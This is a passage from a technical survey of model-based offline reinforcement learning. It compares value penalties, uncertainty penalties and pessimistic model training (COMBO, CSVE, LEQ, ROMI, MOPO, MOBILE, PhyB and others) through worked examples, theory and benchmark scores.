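PLATO gains little or nothing over CSRO on the Hopper tasks but much more on the Walker tasks, especially with varying friction. MerPO matches PLATO on Hopper with varying mass and falls behind it on the rest, even though MerPO trains further on data from each test task. PLATO and MerPO differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the critic's training data.

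The results also cannot be compared directly with TAVT's, because the two methods are tested on opposite kinds of unfamiliar mass. PLATO trains on mass multipliers between 0.66 and 1.52 and tests below 0.53 and above 1.95, while TAVT tests on masses between those of its two groups of training robots. Jeong and colleagues tried a layout closer to TAVT's, in which a four-legged robot had to reach goals inside a ring of training goals. Pushing latents outwards moved them in the wrong direction in this case. PLATO did no better than CSRO, given the variation between runs, and pushing the latents in random directions worked better. TAVT has no results for robots heavier than all its training robots, and neither paper tests the other's rule for training the critic.

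## Penalties on the value of unfamiliar states

Unlike state regularisation, a second group of methods lowers the critic's values at unfamiliar states regardless of the recorded outcome. These methods differ in which states they penalise and how they set the size of the penalty.

### Lower values on rollouts, higher values on recordings

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 method without a dynamics model, adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the Q-values of unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. It does this only in recorded states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, applied the same idea to the states that a policy reaches in a learned model. COMBO generates data as MOPO does, drops MOPO's penalty on uncertain rewards, and trains its critic to minimise

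β (E_ρ[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) + ½ E_f[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

E_ρ averages over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model, and E_D averages over the recorded ones. The last term is the ordinary Bellman loss on a mixture of transitions, of which a fraction f is recorded. β sets the strength of the penalty.

If the critic could store a separate value for every state-action pair, minimising this loss would give

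Q(s, a) = target − β [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / d_f(s, a)

where ρ and d are the frequencies of the pair in the rollouts and in the recordings, and d_f = f d + (1 − f) ρ. Take β = 1 and f = 0.5. A pair that occurs only in rollouts loses 2, a pair that occurs only in the recordings gains 2, and a pair that is equally common in both keeps its target. Bootstrapping repeats the deduction at every step, so the value of a policy that never left unrecorded pairs could end up 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200 too low. For the robot that earns 4 per step, that is half of its true value.

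For a large enough β, COMBO's critic does not overestimate the average value of the policy's actions over the starting states. CQL has a stronger guarantee, which holds at every recorded state. Yu and colleagues regard COMBO's weaker guarantee as an advantage, because COMBO can apply most of its pessimism to generated states and may even overestimate some recorded ones.

They also prove that, with high probability, the final policy's return is at most ζ below the behaviour policy's. Error from limited data adds to ζ in proportion to f, and model error adds to it in proportion to 1 − f, so the more accurate the model, the smaller the share of recorded data should be. A term proportional to β reduces ζ if the learned policy's rollouts differ more from the recorded data than the behaviour policy's rollouts do. That is a reasonable assumption, since the model was trained on the behaviour policy's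 data.

COMBO did best when the task differed from the one the data was collected for. On the HalfCheetah jumping task it returned 5,308.7, against 4,016.6 for MOPO and 741.1 for CQL. When a robot arm had to learn to close a door using data from policies rewarded for opening it, COMBO succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time, against 65.8 per cent for MOPO and 36.7 per cent for CQL.

Without using a simulator, the procedure for choosing β and f tries a few settings and keeps the one with the lowest E_ρ[Q] − E_D[Q], the bracketed term in the loss. This guards against settings that overestimate generated pairs, but it would also favour a setting that pushes their values far too low.

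### Penalising the neighbourhood of recorded states

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, found that slightly perturbing the state considerably changed the Q-values of a critic trained with CQL on Walker2d medium. The policy's performance also dropped when they perturbed its observations. Their remedy, which uses no dynamics model, considers all states ŝ within a small distance ε of a recorded state s and adds two terms to the critic's loss.

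The first term smooths the critic by penalising differences in Q-value between a recorded state s and a perturbed state ŝ. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a) for the recorded action a, the loss is (1 − τ)δ² if δ is positive and τδ² if it is negative, where τ is at most 0.5. Training uses the ŝ that makes this loss largest. With τ = 0.2, a perturbed state whose Q-value is 10 higher than the recorded state's gives a loss of 80, and one whose Q-value is 10 lower gives a loss of 20.

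Flattening alone carries a risk, because a dangerous state next to a good one may inherit its high value. A robot just past the point of falling is the obvious case. The second term therefore lowers Q-values at perturbed states, for the action the policy would take there:

Q(ŝ, â) ← Q(ŝ, â) − u(ŝ, â)

Here u is the standard deviation of the estimates from ten critics. If u is 5, this term pushes each estimate down by 5, and it keeps lowering them for as long as the critics disagree. Only Bellman training at the nearby recorded states and the flattening term keep the values from falling.

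Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the loss, in problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of an uncertainty penalty along the best policy's path. Flattening makes this bound smaller than the one for PBRL, an earlier method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions only in recorded states. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

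RORL averaged 85.7 over fifteen D4RL datasets with ten critics. EDAC averaged 82.9 with 10 to 50 critics, depending on the task, and only 71.2 when Yang and colleagues limited it to ten. They also removed RORL's loss terms one at a time on Walker2d medium and measured the return while an attacker distorted the robot's observations. Removing the penalty on perturbed states reduced the return most, and removing the critic smoothing reduced it least. This suggests that lowering values matters more than smoothing them, although the test measured robustness to bad observations, not value bias.

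In the benchmark runs, RORL used ε between 0.001 and 0.01 on normalised states, so its penalty covers only states very close to the recorded ones. A five-step rollout may reach states well outside that region.

### Penalising state values one step from the data

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a dynamics model to decide which states to penalise. Their method, CSVE, trains a separate network V(s) for the value of a state under the current policy. It takes a recorded state, lets the policy choose an action and has the model predict one step. The loss then lowers V at the predicted states and raises it at the recorded ones:

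½ E_D[(V(s) − target)²] + α (E_d[V(s′)] − E_D[V(s)])

The distribution d is that of the predicted states. With a separate value for every state, the result would be

V(s) = target − α [d(s) / d_u(s) − 1]

where d_u(s) is the frequency of the state in the data. Suppose that there are only two states, that each makes up half of the data, and that the model predicts the first 80 per cent of the time. With α = 10, the first state loses 6 and the second gains 6. Averaged over the predicted states, the deduction is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6. Averaged over the recorded states, it is zero.

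The theorems generalise these two results. For a large enough α, the average of V over the penalised states is no higher than the true average. Over the recorded states, the average can exceed the true average only by a term that reflects limited data. The penalty also widens the gap between the values of recorded and penalised states, which Chen and colleagues describe as a soft "river" of low values around the dataset. Their bound on the penalised states resembles COMBO's, which is about starting states, but holds for many distributions of states.

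The theorems assume that every penalised state also occurs in the data, because otherwise d_u(s) is zero and the formula divides by zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the predicted states that cause the most trouble, which are those missing from the data. In practice, no squared-error term counteracts the penalty at such a state, so a fixed α would keep pushing V down there.

An adaptive weight α limits how far the penalty pushes values overall. Training raises α while the average value of predicted states exceeds that of recorded states by more than a budget τ, and lowers α otherwise. With a budget of 10, averages of 305 for predicted states and 290 for recorded states would make α grow. If the penalty brought the predicted average down to 298, α would start to shrink. Because this controls only an average, the values of some predicted states may stay too high while others fall.

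CSVE uses generated states less than COMBO does. Its Q-function trains only on recorded transitions, with r + γV(s′) as the target, so no predicted state enters a Bellman target. The actor mostly imitates recorded actions, weighting those with high estimated values more heavily. It also receives a bonus for actions whose predicted next states have high V. The penalty matters mainly because it makes this bonus small for actions that lead away from the data. A moderate bonus improved the final policy on the medium datasets, but too large a bonus degraded it or made it collapse.

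On the twelve D4RL datasets for which both have scores, CSVE averages 67.3 and COMBO 64.1. CSVE does better on seven of them, so the difference is slight. CSVE has a larger lead over AWAC, which has the same kind of actor but no value penalty and no bonus, averaging 74.8 against 65.8 over fifteen datasets. More than half of that lead comes from HalfCheetah expert, where AWAC scored 20.0 and CSVE 93.8.

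### The objection that good predictions pay too

COMBO lowers the Q-value of a state-action pair that occurs only in rollouts by β / (1 − f), whether or not the model's prediction was accurate. This is a weakness, because an accurate prediction of a good but unrecorded state receives the same penalty as one that puts the robot's foot inside the floor. Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, point out that the penalty falls on all rollout data, including the states that their own method adds. They treat this as a property of COMBO, not a fault.

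COMBO's deduction shrinks, or becomes a bonus, for state-action pairs that are common in the recordings. The penalty therefore measures unfamiliarity, which is often a fair substitute for error. But it works against the main reason for using a model, which is to learn about good states that nobody recorded. CSVE's penalty has the same limitation.

Modhe and colleagues wanted more unfamiliar states. They argue that short rollouts from recorded states miss regions where the model is still accurate. Their method moves a recorded state a few small steps up or down the gradient of the Q-function. It keeps the new state only if the ensemble's disagreement there lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles of disagreement on recorded states. This excludes both states where the model may be unreliable and near-copies of recorded states. At least half of all rollouts start from the states it keeps,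 and the method applies COMBO's loss to the results.

Modhe and colleagues tuned the method on Walker2d medium-replay, where the score rose from 32.1 to 70.9 and the average Q-value on the dataset was lower throughout training. They suggest that the lower values explain the gain, but their other results weaken that explanation. When they trained on the first half of the dataset or less, the Q-values were still lower than COMBO's but the scores were about the same. With the same settings on the other eleven locomotion datasets, the method scored higher than their run of COMBO on three and lower on eight.

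In that comparison, the open-source version of COMBO that Modhe and colleagues ran scored below the originally reported results on ten of the twelve datasets. On Hopper medium-expert, it scored 34.6, compared with 111.1 originally. Differences in tuning, code or dataset release could have contributed.

### Taking a low expectile of the model's returns

A fairer penalty would depend on how much the model's predictions for a state disagree. LEQ, the method in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024), obtains such a penalty by changing how the critic averages over sampled targets, without explicitly estimating uncertainty.

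Ordinary squared-error training makes Q settle at the average of its targets y. LEQ weights the two kinds of error differently. With u = Q − y, the loss on generated data is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| u²

where 1(u > 0) equals 1 if the estimate is above the target and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.1, being above the target costs nine times as much as being below it by the same amount. The value that minimises this loss is called the τ-expectile, and at τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average.

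Suppose that five rollouts start from the same state with the same action. In four, the robot keeps walking and the target is 300. In the fifth it stumbles, and the target is 100. The average is 260. For τ = 0.1, Q settles where the pulls balance:

4 × 0.1 × (300 − Q) = 1 × 0.9 × (Q − 100)

This gives Q ≈ 162. With τ = 0.3, Q is about 226. If all five rollouts give 300, Q settles at 300 for any τ, so a generated state gets no penalty when the predictions agree, however unfamiliar it is. The predictions can also agree and be wrong. If the real robot would fall and every network in the ensemble misses it, the expectile is still 300. When the environment itself is random, LEQ lowers the value of a risky action even if the model predicts the probabilities correctly.

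The critic also trains on recorded transitions, with the ordinary squared error. The actor's update is likewise cautious. At τ = 0.1, it gives a weight of 0.9 to rollouts whose return is below the critic's estimate and 0.1 to the others. Targets come from ten-step rollouts and combine the returns over different numbers of steps.

The clearest results are on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and learns almost nothing from the reward until it reaches the goal. Scores are success rates in per cent. In the table, IQL (implicit Q-learning) uses no dynamics model, IQL-TD-MPC adds one to IQL, and TAP plans with a network trained to predict whole sequences.

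| Maze and dataset | IQL | IQL-TD-MPC | TAP | LEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umaze | 87.5 | 52.0 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| Umaze, diverse | 62.2 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 88.8 | 78.0 | 58.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 40.3 | 85.0 | 46.2 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 4.0 | 82.0 | 60.2 |
| Ultra, play | 8.3 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| Ultra, diverse | 15.6 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 55.8 |

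MOBILE scored zero on all eight. LEQ averages about 59, IQL about 50 and TAP about 65, so LEQ's lead is over other model-based methods and on the largest mazes. Its scores also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 33 across five runs on the medium "play" dataset. (In their ablations, Park and Lee give 50.2 for that dataset instead of 58.8.)

The low expectile explains only part of the jump from zero. Park and Lee rebuilt MOBILE with some of LEQ's technical settings, and its average success rate was still under 2 per cent. It rose to about 27 per cent when they cut the weight of generated data in the critic's loss from 0.95 to 0.25. A higher discount factor and longer rollouts brought it to about 36 per cent.

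They then compared the two penalties inside LEQ. With one-step targets, the expectile averaged 47 and MOBILE's penalty 42, a small difference given the spread between runs. With the blended ten-step targets, the expectile reached 58 while MOBILE's penalty stayed at 42. The expectile seems to help mainly with longer returns.

LEQ fails as the arithmetic predicts. In the medium mazes, every learned model predicts that the robot can walk through the wall between some nearby positions. On Hopper and Walker2d, scores often climb high and then drop suddenly to zero, mainly because the models sometimes fail to predict a fall. LEQ also needs the true rule for when an episode ends. With a learned rule, its average score on AntMaze dropped from 58 to 29. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, LEQ averages 77, slightly below MOBILE's 80.

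### Training the model to predict bad outcomes

Pessimism can also enter through the dynamics model. RAMBO (2022) trains the model adversarially to lower the policy's value while still fitting the recorded data. The coefficient λ, which sets the weight on lowering the value, is only 0.0003 in its published settings. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* reports that on HalfCheetah medium-expert, raising λ from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the Q-values, but at 0.05 and 0.1 they fell without limit.

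The replacement, ROMI, gives the model a definite value to aim for. For each recorded transition, it samples several states within a distance ξ of the recorded next state s′ and finds the lowest value V among them. The loss on the model is

(E[V(ŝ′)] − min_i V(s̃′_i))²

where ŝ′ is the model's prediction and s̃′_i are the sampled states. Suppose that s′ is worth 300 and that three samples around it are worth 310, 295 and 260. The model learns to predict a next state worth 260. With a reward of 4, the generated target becomes 4 + 0.99 × 260 = 261.4, where the recorded transition would give 301. TAVT's mixing rule also replaces the next state in the target, but it moves a generated state towards a recorded one, and ROMI moves the prediction towards the worst state nearby.

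This loss constrains the value of the predicted state but not the state itself, so the model could satisfy it with a state that the robot would never reach. ROMI therefore fits the model to the recordings as usual but weights each transition, and a second network sets the weights so that the fitted model also does well on the value loss. With the value loss alone, prediction errors grew along the rollouts and scores fell on both datasets tested.

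ROMI comes with a two-sided bound. For every generated state and action,

Q_true − γ(ε₁ + ε₂)/(1 − γ) ≤ Q ≤ Q_true + γε₁/(1 − γ)

Here ε₁ is the largest gap between the value the model predicts and the low value it should predict. ε₂ is the largest gap between the value of the true next state and that low value, and it grows with ξ. At γ = 0.99, the upper limit on overestimation is 99ε₁. If V has Lipschitz constant L and the model's prediction error is at most ε, then ε₁ is at most L(ε + ξ). With L = 200 and ε = ξ = 0.1, Q could be 3,960 too high, when the highest return a robot can get is 400. The bound also loosens as ξ grows, although a larger ξ is meant to make the method more cautious.

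The proof treats the dynamics fitted to the recordings as the true ones, so Q_true is the value in a fitted model, and the upper limit leaves out errors in that fit. The derivation also equates two worst cases that can differ. The first allows any distribution of next states whose average distance from the fitted prediction is at most ξ, and the second allows each state to move by at most ξ. Suppose the robot falls, with a value of 0, once it is 0.2 away from s′, every closer state is worth 300, and ξ = 0.1. No state within 0.1 is a fall, so the second worst case is 300. But a distribution with half its weight on the fall and half on s′ has an average distance of 0.1 and a value of 150. ROMI uses the second, milder version, so it can miss a sharp drop in value just beyond ξ.

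The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, with ξ ranging from 0.01 to 10, larger settings gave clearly lower Q-values, and training never collapsed. Over the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, ROMI averaged 79.5 and RAMBO 67.0. MOBILE averaged 71.5 with the same one million training steps as ROMI, but its published average of 80.0 comes from three million, so ROMI's advantage over MOBILE may be that it needs fewer steps. On NeoRL, a benchmark with the same three robots, ROMI totalled 472.2 over nine datasets, a little above CQL's 466.3.

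A 2025 method for auto-bidding, in which software bids for advertising space on an advertiser's behalf, trains its critic on a similar worst case. It finds the highest Q-value available in each of several predicted next states and uses the lowest of these. If the best actions in three predicted states are worth 300, 280 and 120, it uses 120, so a single bad prediction sets the value. LEQ's estimate would be somewhat higher because it also takes the two better predictions into account.

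### Steering the policy back to familiar states

SCAS (2024) and DASP (AAAI 2026) also address unfamiliar states, but they steer the policy back towards familiar states and do not train the critic on synthetic ones. A value penalty discourages the walking robot from entering a posture that nobody recorded, while these methods aim to help it recover if it stumbles into one. Their critics can still overrate unrecorded actions, as any offline critic can.

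"State regularisation" and similar phrases are confusing in this literature partly because the methods they describe change different things. TAVT changes the next state inside the target. RORL changes the output of the critic and the actor around a recorded state, and CSVE changes the value assigned to a predicted state. SCAS and DASP change where the policy goes.

The settings are also easy to confuse. TAVT's ε_reg is the weight on the generated state, so raising it makes the method less cautious. RORL's ε and ROMI's ξ are distances around a recorded state, so raising them applies the pessimism to more states.

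## Penalties on rewards where the model is uncertain

COMBO lowers the value of an accurate prediction as much as that of a wrong one. A penalty can be more selective if its size follows the dynamics model's own uncertainty. MOPO introduced the standard form in 2020, subtracting the penalty from the generated reward:

r̃ = r − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The critic trains on r̃ instead of r.

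### The lower-bound argument

Yu and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a policy's return in the penalised model cannot exceed its return in the real environment. Their argument starts from the error that one wrong prediction causes:

G(s, a) = E[V(ŝ′)] − E[V(s′)]

The averages run over the model's predictions ŝ′ and the real outcomes s′. V is the policy's true value function, not the critic's estimate. Now imagine an episode in which the model supplies the first j transitions and the real environment supplies the rest. At j = 0 the expected return is the true one, and as j grows it approaches the return in the model. Raising j by one changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at the state reached after j steps. Adding up all these changes gives

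model return − true return = γ Σ γ^t E[G(s_t, a_t)]

where the states and actions come from running the policy in the model. Subtracting γG(s, a) from every reward would therefore recover the true return exactly. Nobody can compute G, because V is unknown, so MOPO subtracts something at least as large. Four premises make this work.

The model and the real environment must have the same reward function, but in practice the network also predicts the reward. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as one more component of the next state, in which case u must also bound the reward error.

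If a robot's reward is at most 4 per step, V lies between 0 and 400, so G is at most 400 times the total-variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. A Lipschitz constant for V would also bound G, but Yu and colleagues prefer the reward-based bound because a fixed dataset is usually not enough to verify such a constant.

The error estimate u is valid if it is at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. Most of the argument depends on this. With λ = 0.99 × 400 = 396, the penalty λu is then at least γG everywhere, so the penalised return is a lower bound for every policy. Even then, the penalty can be very large. If the two distributions differ by only 0.01, it is at least 3.96, nearly the whole reward of 4.

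**Successful optimisation.** The algorithm must find the policy π̂ with the highest return in the penalised model. Its true return then satisfies, for any other policy π,

return of π̂ ≥ return of π − 2λ ε_u(π)

where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's path in the model. The factor of 2 arises because the penalty takes λε_u(π) from π's return, and the model may already understate that return by as much again. If u is 0.001 at every step, ε_u is 0.1 and π̂ can fall short of π by up to 79. The behaviour policy stays near the recordings, where u should be small, so π̂ should be roughly as good or better.

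The same argument works from any starting state. A critic that had learned the exact values of the penalised model would therefore never overestimate, but real critics learn from short rollouts and do not reach those values.

### One penalty, two outcomes

Suppose the robot can take a short step, which the recordings cover well, or the unrecorded lunge. The model predicts a reward of 4 for both. It predicts a next state worth 300 for the short step and 340 for the lunge, so the ordinary targets are 301 and 340.6. If u is 0.02 for the short step and 0.5 for the lunge, and λ = 100, the penalised targets are 299 and 290.6, so the policy takes the short step.

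If the lunge would really end in a fall, the penalty has prevented that fall. The lunge's value is still inaccurate, because the correct target is 4 and the penalised target is 286.6 too high. A penalty far smaller than the model's error can therefore be enough to rank the actions correctly.

If the lunge works and leads to a state worth 340, the targets are the same and the policy still takes the short step, giving up 39.6. Any λ above 82.5 leads to this choice, and any smaller λ makes the robot lunge whether or not it falls. No λ gives the right choice in both cases, because u is the same in both.

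In the original D4RL experiments, the penalty usually did more good than harm. MOPO scored higher than plain MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets and averaged 36.7 against 23.5. The exception was Hopper medium-expert, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and behaviour cloning 111.9.

### Estimating the uncertainty

In its experiments, MOPO sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own output. Yu and colleagues say that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand to compensate.

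A network's predicted spread and the disagreement between networks can differ widely. Suppose one network predicts a knee speed of 2.0 and another predicts 3.0, each with a spread of 0.1. MOPO's uncertainty estimate is 0.1. MOReL, another method from 2020, uses the largest difference between two networks' average predictions, which is 1.0. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble combines the spread and the disagreement, giving √(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51.

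Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared uncertainty estimates with the model's true error. They first tested models on data recorded from other policies. They then trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the generated trajectories in the simulator. A value of 1 in the table would mean that the estimate ranks transitions in the same order as the true error.

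| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's largest difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation was slightly better than the other two. On HalfCheetah, all three were weakest on the policies that exploit the model, where a penalty is needed most. The theory requires an estimate to be at least as large as the error, but an estimate can rank the errors perfectly and still be smaller than all of them.

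Lu and colleagues also found that the successful uncertainty estimates follow the model's error more closely than the distance from the recorded data, and can be low far from that data. This is an advantage over COMBO's rule for learning good behaviour that was not recorded, but a drawback if the critic's values far from the data are untrained.

### Measuring disagreement about the Bellman target

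Uncertainty about the next state matters only as far as it changes the value. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* that MOPO's estimate is a loose bound on the error in the Bellman target. Their method, MOBILE, samples next states from the ensemble, computes a target for each and uses the spread of the targets as u.

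Suppose three networks predict quite different arm positions, but all three states have a value of 300. MOPO's rule may impose a large penalty, while MOBILE's spread is 0. If the networks instead predict almost identical postures, but one posture is just past the point of falling, the values might be 300, 300 and 0. MOBILE's spread is then about 140 after discounting.

Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that MOBILE estimates this spread from only ten samples, so the penalty is noisy and slows training. Their method, MOMBO, passes a whole normal distribution through the critic instead of individual states. Each layer of the critic first computes weighted sums, for which the new average and variance follow exactly if the inputs are independent. It then replaces negative numbers by zero.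 For an input with average μ and standard deviation σ, the average after this step is

μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. An input with average 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out with average 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. MOMBO treats the result as normal again and moves to the next layer. At the end it has an average m and a standard deviation σ_Q for the next state's Q-value, and the target is r + γm − βγσ_Q, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This costs about as much as two passes through the critic.

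Part of the case for MOMBO is an illustration in which it gives a much narrower distribution than 10,000 samples do. This is weak evidence, because more samples should make the measured spread more reliable but not smaller, and MOMBO ignores correlations between the critic's units. A better test compares each penalty with the actual error in the Bellman target during ten evaluation episodes. The percentages below are averages over the twelve D4RL datasets.

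| Method | Penalty covers the error | Final score | Average score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6% | 67.6 | 57.5 |
| MOBILE | 33% | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| MOMBO | 41% | 79.5 | 70.5 |

So the key premise of the lower bound fails most of the time for all three methods. The average penalty was also below the average error on every dataset. Akgül and colleagues conclude that the sampling methods use larger penalties than necessary, but these figures suggest the opposite. The penalties seem to work by changing which actions look best, as in the lunge example, rather than by guaranteeing low values.

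MOMBO learns faster than MOBILE but does not reach a higher final score. Its advantage is clearer on datasets that mix random behaviour with 1 per cent of better data. On these, MOMBO averaged 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9, with all three using one shared penalty strength.

### Correcting the model with recorded values

Another response to unreliable uncertainty estimates is to make the model more accurate where its accuracy affects the critic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, found that MOPO's uncertainty estimate barely rises when they remove training data, even though the model has less to learn from. VIPO therefore adds a term to the model's training loss that penalises the difference between two value estimates, one learned directly from the recordings and the other computed through the model's predictions.

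For the walking robot, suppose the recordings give a state a value of 301, while the model's predicted reward and next state give 320. VIPO trains the model to reduce this gap of 19, even if the predicted joint angles are nearly correct. ROMI also uses values to train its model, but it steers predictions towards the worst nearby state, whereas VIPO aims for agreement with the data.

The added term cut the model's prediction error by about 30 per cent, and VIPO outscored earlier methods on almost all D4RL and NeoRL tasks. But value estimates from the recorded data are reliable only near recorded states, so the correction is weakest for the unfamiliar transitions that the penalty is meant to catch.

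### Penalising low density

GORMPO, the method in Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, bases its penalty on the recordings instead of the ensemble. It trains a network to estimate how probable a pair of next state and action is in the data, and sets

u = tanh(max(τ_d − log p(ŝ′, a), 0))

where p is the estimated density and τ_d a threshold. If τ_d = −10, a pair with log-density −9 has no penalty, one at −10.5 has u = 0.46, and one at −13 has u = 0.995. The tanh function caps u at 1, because different density estimators produce numbers on very different scales.

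Tumay and colleagues replace MOPO's premise about u with assumptions that tie the model's error to the density. Their lower bound then loses

(γ c ε_approx + λ ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ)

where c is the largest possible value and the three ε terms bound the model error that density does not explain, the density error and the reward error. Covering reward error explicitly is an improvement on MOPO's proof. With c = 400 and γ = 0.99, though, an ε_approx of 0.01 alone costs 396, so the guarantee is nearly empty for realistic models.

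One study compared five density estimators on medium-expert D4RL data after removing 22 to 27.5 per cent of the transitions, concentrated in one region. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Robot | MBPO | MBPO with best density penalty | MOBILE | MOBILE with best density penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 | 106.0 |
| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 113.0 |
| Walker2d | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 | 118.0 |

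Used alone, the density penalty helps on HalfCheetah but fails on the two robots whose episodes end when the robot falls. Added to MOBILE, it makes a visible difference only on Hopper, where MOBILE's scores had a standard deviation of 24.5 across runs. The comparison favours the penalty, because the table shows the best of five estimators and the researchers tuned λ with 100 episodes in the simulator.

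Policies were usually better when the estimator detected unfamiliar data better, but Hopper was an exception. There, the estimator that best separated familiar from unfamiliar data scored 95.5, while a diffusion model that barely separated them scored 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's low densities pushed u close to 1 almost everywhere. This would make the method cautious about generated data in general, much like COMBO.

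The task, based on records of patients with a failing heart, was to reduce the support from a mechanical pump while keeping the patient stable. In a simulator built from such records, two GORMPO variants earned more reward than MOBILE, but no method was best on all three of reward, successful weaning and smooth control.

### Averaging over the most pessimistic models

PhyB, the method in Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, subtracts nothing from the reward. It treats the ensemble as a set of candidate environments and gives more weight to those in which the policy does badly. For each state and action it draws ten networks from a larger pool, computes the expected next-state value q_i under each and keeps the five lowest. The target is

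r + γ Σ α_i q_i, with α_i proportional to exp(−q_i / λ)

λ sets how evenly the weight spreads over the five networks. At the default of 0.33, networks with q_i of 299, 300 and 301 would get 95, 5 and 0.2 per cent of the weight. If one network predicts a fall and the others do not, almost all the weight goes to that network. When Q-values are in the hundreds, the rule is therefore close to taking the lowest q_i, unless the networks nearly agree. PhyB also keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

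The supporting theorem assumes that the true dynamics are probably among the sampled networks, with probability δ that they are not. The value PhyB maximises can exceed the true return by at most a term proportional to δ / (1 − γ)³, plus λγ log k / (1 − γ), where k is the number of networks it keeps. The second term remains even when δ = 0, and is about 53 at the default settings, although Lin and colleagues describe the value as a strict lower bound in that case. At γ = 0.99, (1 − γ)³ is one millionth, so even a small δ makes the guarantee useless. In practice, PhyB's value estimates on HalfCheetah stayed just below the true return throughout training, which is more direct evidence against overestimation than any of the reward-penalty scores.

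PhyB averaged 91.0 over eighteen D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for PMDB, an earlier method that also samples from a set of models. Over the twelve kinds of dataset used to compare MOPO, MOBILE and MOMBO, PhyB averaged 81.7, about two points more than MOBILE. Replacing the weighted average with a single network from the pessimistic five lowered the mean score on the twelve datasets tested from 103.1 to 92.0. Increasing the pessimism by drawing twelve networks instead of five, while still keeping five, lowered the score on HalfCheetah medium-expert from 113.9 to 106.4. In a simulated task of selling an asset at a random exchange rate, PhyB scored 101.6, about the same as RAMBO (99.6) and TD3+BC (100.4), a simple method without a model.

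### When the models agree and the critic is wrong

A penalty on model uncertainty answers the question of whether the predicted transition is right. It carries no information about whether the critic has ever trained at the state that the transition reaches. In the earlier rollout example, where the critic valued the untrained last state D at 600 instead of 400, the penalised target for the state before it, C, is

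4 − λu + 0.99 × 600 = 598 − λu

so the penalty must reach 198 to correct it. If every network predicts D accurately, u is close to zero and the target stays near 598 at any λ. Improving the model, as VIPO does, shrinks the disagreement further while D's value remains untrained. That is how Sims and colleagues could make penalised methods collapse by giving them exact dynamics. MOMBO's deduction also vanishes when the predicted next state has no variance, and PhyB's weighted average equals the ordinary one when all its networks agree.

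Even a penalty that stays above zero may not stop the values from growing. Suppose again that the network always values D at 5 per cent more than C, and that the penalty is a fixed 10. Each round of training then sets

Q(C) ← 4 − 10 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q(C)

The multiplier is still about 1.04, so an estimate grows without limit if it starts above 152 and falls without limit if it starts below. MOBILE's penalty can prevent this because it scales with the Q-values. If the spread of the next-state values is 6 per cent of Q(C) and the target deducts the whole spread, the multiplier drops to 0.98 and Q(C) settles at about 201. The penalty works only while the networks disagree about the next-state values.

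GORMPO's density penalty depends on the recorded data, so it would remain even if the model were perfect. Since u cannot exceed 1, the penalty subtracts at most λ from the reward, so a Q-value estimate that is already large enough will keep growing. The penalty also applies to good states that are missing from the data, even when the model predicts them correctly, which uncertainty penalties were designed to avoid.

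## Generating longer trajectories to rely less on the critic

A longer rollout gives the critic's value at an unfamiliar state less weight in the target, because predicted rewards make up more of it. Unlike a penalty, a longer rollout does not lower the value itself.

### The multi-step target

An ordinary Bellman target consists of one reward and the critic's value at the next state. A multi-step target adds up H generated rewards before it uses the critic:

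r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V(ŝ_H)

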